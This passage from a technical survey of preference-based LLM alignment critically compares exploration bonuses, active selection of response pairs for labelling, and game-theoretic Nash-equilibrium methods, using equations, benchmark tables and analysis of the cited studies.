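
$$B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

They proved that this differs from the full bonus by at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the KL divergence between the reward-maximising policy and the reference policy. This bound is negligible for the tiny $\beta$ in the theorem, but not for the $\beta$ of 0.1 in the experiments. If the best answer has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.9, the KL divergence is 10.5 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.53 in a bonus that always lies between 0 and 1.

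The shortened bonus also makes SE-POPO very similar to XPO, since both now lower the probability of stored responses. They still use different weights, and in SE-POPO this effect weakens as a response's probability moves away from its reference value. Online DPO and XPO used the same sampling scheme in these experiments, so the experiments do not test the changing sampler, which removes the exponential factor in the proof.

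DEPO's main idea is that the policy can increase its bonus by writing fresh responses with a large radius. Stored responses undermine this, because with a stored pair and frozen features, the radius is a constant that training cannot change. It affects the gradient only through the slope of the logistic function. The tuned scale sets the radius of a typical pair to about 0.02, which changes that slope by at most 2%. If the code follows the printed formula, deleting the radius would have almost no effect on training. The printed formula also raises the probability of the stored response, whereas SE-POPO's lowers it, though this may be a misprint.

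### Whether exploration causes the gain

A bonus can help by leading the policy to write more informative responses for the next round of labelling, or by changing the policy directly, like any other extra term in a loss. Only the first effect is exploration. The scores after each round help to separate the two. In the first round, every method trains on responses from the same starting model, so any lead after that round can't come from better data.

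| Method and test | Lead over online DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, AlpacaEval 2 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| SELM on Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM on Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| VPO on Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| SE-POPO, held-out prompts | +0.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| SE-POPO, AlpacaEval prompts | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| DEPO, held-out prompts | +0.2 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
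| DEPO, AlpacaEval prompts | +2.1 | +2.4 | +1.6 |

XPO, SELM and the two held-out rows show no lead at first and a small one later, as expected if exploration helps. VPO shows the reverse pattern. On the AlpacaEval prompts, with the training labeller as judge, SE-POPO and DEPO already have their whole lead after the first round, before exploration could have helped. Longer answers are a plausible explanation for SE-POPO's lead. After one round, its answers averaged 1,797 characters, compared with 1,645 for online DPO, and this test does not correct for length. Chen and colleagues expect such an effect, since lowering the probability of stored responses encourages longer ones.

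The bonuses are also weak. At the start of training, the DPO loss has a gradient of magnitude $\beta/2$, or 0.05, with respect to each response's log-probability. The gradient from XPO's bonus in the original study was 0.00001, which is 5,000 times smaller. In Chen and colleagues' runs, XPO's bonus was 50 times weaker than the DPO term and SE-POPO's was 20 times weaker. A small gradient in a consistent direction can add up over training, but a term 5,000 times weaker than the main loss is unlikely to cause much exploration. SE-POPO's best $\alpha$ was also the largest value in the search. The search used AlpacaEval scores, which favours both bonus methods over online DPO on that benchmark.

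The DEPO paper has the most ablations, and they weaken its case. Its main results use $\beta=0.03$, while Chen and colleagues used 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, DEPO's win rate on the AlpacaEval prompts, judged by the training labeller, is 92.3%, against 92.4% for SE-POPO, and its GSM8K score is 77.3%, against 77.6%. DEPO's advantage over SE-POPO on these tests could therefore come entirely from a better $\beta$, which might help online DPO just as much.

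Another problem is that DEPO should turn into online DPO as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but the tests of $\alpha$ don't clearly show this. At the smallest weight tried, DEPO wins 72.2% on held-out prompts, close to online DPO's 72.5%, but its average reward is −3.89, compared with −2.36 for online DPO. That gap is larger than the reward online DPO gains in its third round. Either runs vary a great deal or the two setups differ in something besides the bonus. Running the same code with $\alpha=0$ would help show which. The largest weight also does worse than online DPO on both sets of prompts.

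Finally, the paper measures how widely each method's comparisons spread over the 512 feature directions. The ten strongest directions account for 69% of the variation with online DPO and 59% with DEPO, which suggests broader coverage. A second measure, the effective dimension, rises from 73% to 81% of the maximum. But these two measures contradict each other. With $\Sigma=\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top$, the paper defines the effective dimension as

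$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

If ten directions account for 59% of the variation, this can't exceed $10/0.59^2\approx 29$, or 6% of 512, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or use a different definition. Broader coverage of the feature space would also not be enough on its own, because a policy can achieve it by writing unusual responses that are no better.

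A more direct test would swap the data, training plain DPO on comparisons that a bonus-trained policy collected, and training with the bonus on comparisons from plain online DPO. If the bonus helps through exploration, the plain DPO model should now do better. If the bonus works as a regulariser or simply lengthens answers, the model trained with it should still do better.

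## Choosing which responses to label

Active selection changes which comparisons the labeller sees without changing the loss. An exploration bonus does change the loss, and it affects the data only indirectly, through the responses that the trained policy later writes. In active selection, one or more models write several responses to a prompt, and a rule picks two of them to compare. Some rules also choose the prompts. Li and colleagues tried a selection rule with their one-pass estimator, and it clearly helped on only one of two models.

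### The dueling bandit and its two goals

Theorists describe the problem as a contextual dueling bandit. In each round a prompt $x$ arrives, the algorithm picks two responses $y$ and $y'$, and it observes which one wins. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, define the regret of a round as

$$R_t = P(y^* \succ y \mid x) + P(y^* \succ y' \mid x) - 1,$$

where $y^*$ is the best response to the prompt. If both responses are as good as $y^*$, each probability is one half and the regret is zero. If $y^*$ would beat one of them 90% of the time and the other 70% of the time, the regret is 0.6.

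Whether regret matters depends on who does the labelling. A company that asks the users of a live chatbot to compare two answers wants both answers to be good, so it should keep the total regret low. A company that pays annotators cares only about the final policy and the number of labels. Comparing two terrible answers costs it no more than comparing two good ones, so it should choose the most informative comparisons. Bandit theorists call this second goal best-arm identification. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023), one of the first papers to frame RLHF this way, uses a strict version of the goal that measures the final policy by its loss on the prompt where it does worst.

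### Four rules and the pairs they pick

Most selection rules need an estimate of uncertainty. With rewards linear in fixed features $\phi$, the usual choice is a confidence width like the one in pessimistic MLE. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use

$$b_t(x,y,y')=\big\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big\|_{H_t^{-1}}, \qquad H_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta_t)\,z_sz_s^\top,$$

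where $z_s$ is the feature difference in comparison $s$ and $\hat\theta_t$ is the current maximum likelihood estimate.

The common tool for estimating a neural reward model's uncertainty is an epistemic neural network (ENN). It takes an extra input, called an index, and each index value gives a different plausible reward function. In practice, an ENN is usually a set of small "heads" on top of one shared language model. Each head can be the sum of a fixed random network and a trained one. Training makes the heads predict similar rewards for responses like those in the data, while the random networks keep their predictions different elsewhere. The spread of the predictions therefore estimates the uncertainty that more labels could remove, rather than the noise in the labels.

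The rules can pick very different pairs from the same estimates. Suppose three heads score four responses as follows.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −2 |

| Rule | What it looks for | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Largest confidence width | The least certain difference in reward | B and C |
| Largest variance of the predicted choice (infomax) | The most disagreement about the chance of winning | C and D |
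| Double Thompson sampling | The favourites of two randomly drawn heads | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One head's favourite and another's least favourite | A or B, with C or D |

The heads' estimates of B's lead over C range from 2 to 6 points, so the first rule chooses this pair. But they all give B at least an 88% chance of winning, so the label would probably provide little information. Their predicted chances of C beating D range from 27% to 95%, so Infomax chooses that pair, even though neither response could be the best one.

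*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of responses to label matters in practice. Gemini Nano, a small language model, generated 100 candidates for each prompt, and a simulated labeller compared two of them. Gemini Nano was not updated during the experiment. Progress was measured by the win rate of the response that the reward model chose from 100 new ones. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels than choosing pairs at random, and it beat infomax. The paper suggests that infomax can waste labels on responses already known to be poor.

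The SEA algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses Thompson sampling to choose which responses to label while it trains the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, it needed fewer labels to reach a given win rate than XPO or online DPO with random pairs. The same simulated labeller provided the training labels and judged the win rates.

### What active preference optimisation guarantees

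The algorithm of Das and colleagues, active preference optimisation (APO), refits the reward by maximum likelihood after every label. It then looks through all prompts and response pairs and labels the pair with the largest $b_t$. After $T$ labels, the policy answers each prompt with the response that scores highest under the average of all the estimates. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the weights, the theorem says that with high probability

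$$\max_x\big[r^*(x,y^*)-r^*(x,\pi_T(x))\big]\;\lesssim\; d\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the logistic function.

The proof has three steps:

1. The policy gives a bad answer only if it misjudges the reward difference between that answer and the best one. This error is at most the pair's width times a factor that grows very slowly.
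2. The algorithm always labels the widest pair, so every other pair is at least as well measured.
3. Each label shrinks the uncertainty in the direction it tests, so the widths of the chosen pairs have to fall at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$.

Das and colleagues also built an example in which choosing prompts at random fails. In a version with 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, each prompt has a good and a bad answer whose rewards differ by 9.2. The feature difference is $(1,0)$ for 9,999 of the prompts and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for the last one. With at least 98% probability, random selection misses the last prompt and the good answer wins every comparison. Maximum likelihood then puts all the weight on the first feature, and the policy gives the wrong answer to the last prompt. APO labels that prompt in one of its first two rounds, because a label on any other prompt gives no information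 about the second feature.

This failure is severe only by the theorem's measure, which is the loss on the worst prompt. The average loss over all prompts is less than 0.001. A developer might still care if the rare prompts are dangerous, but the example doesn't show that random selection harms typical answers.

The version that Das and colleagues ran on language models chooses batches from existing response pairs and gives all past comparisons equal weight in the matrix. The widths don't change within a batch, so a batch can contain many near-copies of the same comparison. On film reviews with GPT-2, a reward model trained on the 5% of the 5,000 pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Policies trained with PPO against APO's reward models also beat those from random selection by 60 to 40, both on film reviews and on dialogue with a 2B Gemma model. But for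 the dialogue test, the researchers raised the share of near-ties to just over half of the pool's 8,000 pairs so that careful selection would matter more.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, has the largest reported saving. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The simulated labeller is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences, and it draws each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Each of the 200,000 training prompts has one comparison, and labels arrive in batches of 64. The study compares four algorithms.

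| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | When the policy changes | Which pair gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | After all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retrained from the start | Random |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses at random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the largest variance of the predicted choice |

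All four fit the reward model by following the gradient of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, so the study keeps the standard estimator. The policy learns from the reward model's predictions, not directly from the labels. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the online algorithms move the policy in the direction

$$\Big(\hat p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

with a KL penalty that holds the policy near a moving average of its own earlier weights. Asghari and colleagues call the small constant $\epsilon$ an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the two responses in a pair get equal and opposite signals. With it, the update makes a response more likely unless its predicted chance of winning is clearly below one half. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and the nudge prevented this without a lower learning rate. The paper doesn't explain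 why it works.

Information-directed exploration adds an epistemic neural network (ENN) with 100 heads, which increases the number of parameters by less than 5%. In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about water in vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the smallest variance is "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest variance is "positive" and "Neutral", so a label on that pair shows which of two different answers is preferred.

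With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

Training online and choosing which pairs to label each account for part of the saving in labels. Both raised the win rate, but the paper shows online RLHF's results only as a curve and doesn't state how many labels online RLHF needed to match the offline result. Comparing the two online algorithms is a good test of selection because they update the policy in much the same way. Apart from selection, they differ only in the reward model's heads, and a larger head did not help the other algorithms.

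Moving from offline to online changes the training as well as the source of the responses. For every 64 labels, the online policy trains on 512 ordered pairs scored by the reward model, compared with 128 for the offline policy. Half of the first 256 pairs and all of the rest come from the extremes of 16 samples. The offline baseline also lacks the nudge. None of these extras needs more labels, so someone who pays by the label does save money, but a better-trained offline baseline might reduce the saving.

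The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels. To get this figure, Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the best algorithm and of offline RLHF, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each. By this projection, offline RLHF would need a billion labels to catch up, which is 5,000 times as many as in the largest run. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If offline training levels off earlier, no number of labels would be enough, and if the online algorithm levels off first, the saving could be much smaller. The 1,000-fold figure is a guess about the shape of two curves far outside the data.

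The paper proves no theorems about the four algorithms. The main reward model keeps changing the shared network that feeds the heads, so guarantees for fixed features don't apply. The test prompts are new, but the same simulator provides the labels and judges the results, and the paper reports no results from a second judge or a capability benchmark. Some of the tenfold saving may therefore come from learning the simulator's quirks faster. The labels also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlike real people's choices.

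### Large quality gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing pairs of responses to label from a fixed pool. The pool contained responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A large Qwen model scored responses from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response in each pair counted as the winner. The researchers then used each rule's pairs to train an 8B model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

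Four of the rules are heuristics that don't estimate uncertainty:

- **Random** picks any two responses.
- **UltraFeedback** scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others.
- **MaxMin** scores all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- **DeltaQwen** always pairs a 32B Qwen model with a 0.6B one and assumes that the larger model wins, so it needs no labels.

Three rules come from the dueling-bandit literature. InfoMax chooses the pair of responses with the widest confidence interval for the chance that one beats the other. DTS is double Thompson sampling. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any rival, then pairs it with the rival most likely to beat it.

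The last two rules, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB, are new and are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of one response's chance of beating the other. An epistemic neural network (ENN) provides the uncertainty estimates for the five rules that need them.

The table shows how many points each benchmark score rose above the starting model's. The second column gives the average difference between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The mean covers the DPO model's four benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 tests the reward model.

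| Rule | Score gap | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.94 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
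| DTS | 0.27 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The original UltraFeedback pairs gave a mean gain of 3.7 points on the DPO model's benchmarks and 29.5 on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points on the DPO model's benchmarks or 2 points on RewardBench 2.

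DPO's results depend almost entirely on the size of the quality gap. The four rules with an average gap above 1.6 gained at least 11 points, while the other five gained less than 5. Much of this difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, but without that benchmark DRTS still gains 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random selection. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the bandit rules.

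The advantage for reward models is less certain. When the researchers repeated their two rules with five random seeds, the DPO model gained an average of 11.4 with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, still far above random selection. But on RewardBench 2, DeltaUCB averaged 28.2, compared with 33.9 originally, and DRTS averaged 27.7. Both averages are about the same as the single score for random selection. The repeated runs may have used different settings from the original ones, since the best settings differed between DPO and reward modelling.

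It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contribute. MaxMin uses none and does nearly as well with DPO, although it has to score all 30 responses instead of two. Choosing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, as Li and colleagues did, would require less scoring, but the study doesn't include this rule. The ENN also builds on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a strong existing reward model, so the active rules benefit from earlier preference data that random selection doesn't use.

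### Why low regret can make poor training pairs

DTS and MaxMinLCB behaved as expected from their theory, which is the right behaviour for a live chatbot. Their preferred responses averaged 4.86 out of 5, but their rejected responses averaged 4.58 for DTS and 4.68 for MaxMinLCB, so most comparisons were between two excellent answers.

Pairing two excellent responses is a poor choice for DPO, because its loss makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely relative to the reference policy. When the loser is almost as good as the winner, making it less likely discourages an excellent answer. The label also depends heavily on small errors by the judge. In the extreme case of zero regret, both responses are equally good and the label is random. DRTS gives DPO preferred responses that are nearly as good, with an average score of 4.75, but pairs them with rejected ones that average 1.97.

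An experiment with smaller pools supports this explanation. DRTS did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, but with the five largest and the five smallest, its results were competitive with those from the full pool of 30. The problem is partly specific to DPO, though. Random selection and DTS did much better with two other losses, IPO and SimPO, but only with large data sets.

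### Near-ties as the informative pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, have a different goal and recommend nearly the opposite choice. They want a reward model that predicts the right winner for every pair in a pool. Pairs with a large reward gap are easy to get right, so labels should go to pairs with nearly equal rewards.

Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

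$$D_t(z)-|\hat\theta_t^\top z|,$$

where $z$ is the feature difference, $D_t(z)$ is the confidence width and the second term is the estimated reward gap. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 and a width of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 and a width of 0.8. APO would label the first pair because it is less certain. But the sign of its gap is already clear, so the greedy rule labels the second.

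The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width alone. Consider $d$ pairs that share no features, where one has a reward gap of $\epsilon$ and the others have a gap of 1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the width rule needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it spreads them almost evenly across the pairs. The greedy rule needs $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, the width rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

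For a second algorithm, which plans its labels in rounds, Zhao and Jun proved a bound that adapts to the problem. Its main term is

$$\rho^*=\min_\lambda\max_z\frac{\|z\|^2_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{|z^\top\theta^*|^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair gets and $H(\lambda,\theta^*)$ is the resulting information matrix. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this term by more than a constant factor, but the constant grows exponentially with the largest reward gap. It is about 19 when that gap is 5.

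In Zhao and Jun's experiments on human-labelled dialogue, the greedy rule produced more accurate reward models than APO, random selection and three other rules. The features came from a frozen 2B Gemma model, which matches the theory's assumption. The greedy rule's reward models were also better at choosing the best of eight responses, according to two judges, though some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, so they did not test how a better reward model affects one.

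These results don't contradict ActiveUltraFeedback, where DTS and MaxMinLCB, the rules that chose the closest pairs, produced worse reward models than random selection. Zhao and Jun tested on pairs from the data set they selected from, including near-ties. ActiveUltraFeedback tested on RewardBench 2, where a reward model mostly has to tell one good answer from three bad ones, and training on pairs of excellent answers is poor preparation for that.

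### Random pairs from the current policy

Random selection is a much stronger competitor in online DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a rule called active preference learning. This rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy gives its own answers low probability on average. From these prompts, it then labels the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. Both methods had the same labelling budget, and most results are averages over three seeds.

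The study tests 27 combinations of four models with up to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of prompts and several judges. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them. Many of the differences are no larger than the noise, but random selection did better in all six comparisons that used judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study. The table gives the win rate over the starting model and the average change in accuracy on seven capability benchmarks.

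| Policy and prompts | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Qwen 1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
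| Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% | +0.31 | −0.04 |

With active selection, the 7B model's win rate was slightly below 50% according to two of the three judges, so by that measure training had not improved the model.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds for each cycle of labelling and training against 9. This is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels. If people do the labelling, three minutes of computation may cost little compared with their wages, but it is only worthwhile if it reduces the number of labels needed.

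In one run with a 2B Gemma model and a weaker judge, a safety reward model, responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. Across the study, high win rates often came with large losses in capability, and active selection did not reliably prevent these losses.

Active selection did make training steadier in some fragile cases. For the same Gemma model and judge, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and did not fall with active selection. These figures suggest that one of the three random runs collapsed. Across all 27 combinations, average losses of more than 9 points occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. With the 3B Llama model, UltraFeedback prompts and a weak judge, training collapsed under active selection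 rather than random selection. Oh and colleagues think the rule may be useful for reducing variance, but there are too few collapses to be confident even of that.

The DPO loss may explain both the lower win rates and the steadier training. Each comparison updates the policy with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the implicit reward already favours the winner. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. A rule that chooses pairs with the largest margins will often choose ones whose winner the policy already predicts, so the policy changes little.

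Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7B. Their results are good evidence against that rule, but little evidence for or against double Thompson sampling or an ENN.

### How the results fit together

The two studies use different baselines. DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* measures its tenfold saving against offline RLHF. The random baseline in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh and colleagues, already trains on fresh responses from the current policy, so it corresponds to DeepMind's online RLHF, which also beat the offline method by a wide margin. Their results differ only on how much choosing pairs adds, and they tested nearly opposite rules for choosing them. DeepMind's algorithm labels the pairs whose outcome is least certain under its reward model, while Oh and colleagues' rule favours pairs whose outcome is already nearly certain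 under the policy.

The results for infomax, which chooses pairs by uncertainty about the winner, are harder to reconcile. It gave the best policy in the DeepMind study and one of the two worst in ActiveUltraFeedback. All 16 candidates in the DeepMind study come from the current policy and are probably of similar quality, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback uses a pool of 30 models, in which the least predictable answers come from small, erratic ones. DPO then trained the policy to imitate the preferred responses in infomax's pairs, which had an average score of only 3.67, below the average of 4.04 for all responses under random selection.

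The studies also use their labels differently. In the DeepMind study, the labels train only the reward model, which then scores other responses for the policy to learn from, so a comparison of two mediocre answers can still be useful. The reward-model scores in ActiveUltraFeedback are consistent with this. The pairs that InfoMax chose produced one of the two worst DPO models, but the reward model trained on them scored 29.7 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 27.8 for random pairs.

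## Dropping the reward model: preferences as a game

Almost every algorithm covered so far assumes that preferences come from a reward. Another family assumes only a preference function $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the chance that one response beats another. These algorithms have no reward to maximise, so they look for a policy that no other policy beats.

### A cycle that no reward can reproduce

Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No rewards fit these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward 0.42 higher than C's, and C a reward 0.42 higher than B's.

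| Comparison | True win rate | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit ranks two of the three pairs in the wrong order. A policy trained on the fit with a light KL penalty answers A, and a policy that always answers C beats it 60% of the time. The ranking also depends on which pairs the labellers see. If they never compare A with B, the fit puts B first and A last.

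A policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 has no such weakness. Against a rival that always answers A, it wins

$$\tfrac16(50\%)+\tfrac16(10\%)+\tfrac23(60\%)=50\%,$$

and the result is the same against B or C. This mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to another policy.

Other policies can beat the equilibrium's win rate against a particular opponent. If the opponent picks A, B and C equally often, always answering A wins 60% of the time, while the equilibrium wins 50%. AlpacaEval 2 compares every model with one fixed opponent, so a higher score there doesn't show that a policy is closer to the equilibrium.

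Preferences can cycle even when each labeller is consistent. If a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than a reward model does. In their example, a tiny change in group sizes switches which response maximises reward but hardly changes the equilibrium. But mixing the three responses equally doesn't give more people their favourite on average, because everyone gets it a third of the time instead of a third of the people getting it every time.

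A reward model can also rank the wrong answer first when the preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry ranks B first because it wins more often overall. The equilibrium is to answer A. The mistake is small in this case, since B loses to A by only 51 to 49.

### The regularised game and what its theorems bound

Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the average chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The usual game charges both players for moving away from the reference policy:

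$$J(\pi,\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first player maximises $J$ and the second minimises it. The game has a single equilibrium policy $\pi^*$, which both players use, and $J(\pi^*,\pi')\ge\tfrac12$ for every $\pi'$. So $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any policy that is at least as close to the reference policy, but a policy further away may beat it.

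The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\pi)-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi,\pi')=2\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\pi)-1.$$

Without the KL terms, always answering A in the first example has a gap of $2\times0.6-1=0.2$.

Training each new policy to beat the previous one may never reach the equilibrium. The best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. Smaller steps help, but the policy can still circle the equilibrium. Many theorems therefore guarantee only average-iterate convergence, in which the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium. To use that average, a developer would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response. Last-iterate convergence is more useful because the final checkpoint itself approaches the equilibrium.

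For their algorithm, Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues proved the last-iterate bound

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.008$, as in the experiments, the bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates and falls to 0.1 only after 1.25 million. The theorem also assumes exact updates with a known preference function, so it doesn't bound the number of labels needed.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, do bound the number of labels. For a pessimistic offline algorithm, they proved that the shortfall against the worst opponent is of order

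$$\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate preference functions. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. This is a stronger requirement than the single-policy coverage that pessimistic reward methods need. Ye and colleagues doubt that real data meet it. When they used a 7B Gemma model to write data for training a 2B one, the average KL divergence between the two was 456.

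### One update behind four algorithms

The main algorithms approximate versions of the same update:

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=(1-\eta\beta)\log\pi_t(y\mid x)+\eta\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\eta\,P(y\succ\nu_t\mid x)+\text{const}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\nu_t$ is the opponent in round $t$. A response gains probability if it beats the opponent more often than other responses do, and the update also pulls the policy back toward the reference policy.

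| Algorithm | Opponent $\nu_t$ | Pull towards reference | Convergence theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Yes | Last iterate |
| SPPO | Current policy | No | Average |
| DNO | Current policy | No | Average |
| INPO | Current policy | Yes | Average and last iterate |

In each round, a response's average win rate against the opponent $\nu_t$, $P(y\succ\nu_t\mid x)$, acts as its reward. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, this win rate ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, whatever the opponent. The game therefore changes which responses training favours only when preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry.

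Nash-MD's opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, proportional to $\pi_t^{1-\eta\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta\beta}$. The language-model version approximates Nash-MD's update with policy gradients, which make a response more likely when it beats a sample from the opponent.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. It samples several responses, estimates each one's win rate $\hat P$ against the others and minimises

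$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

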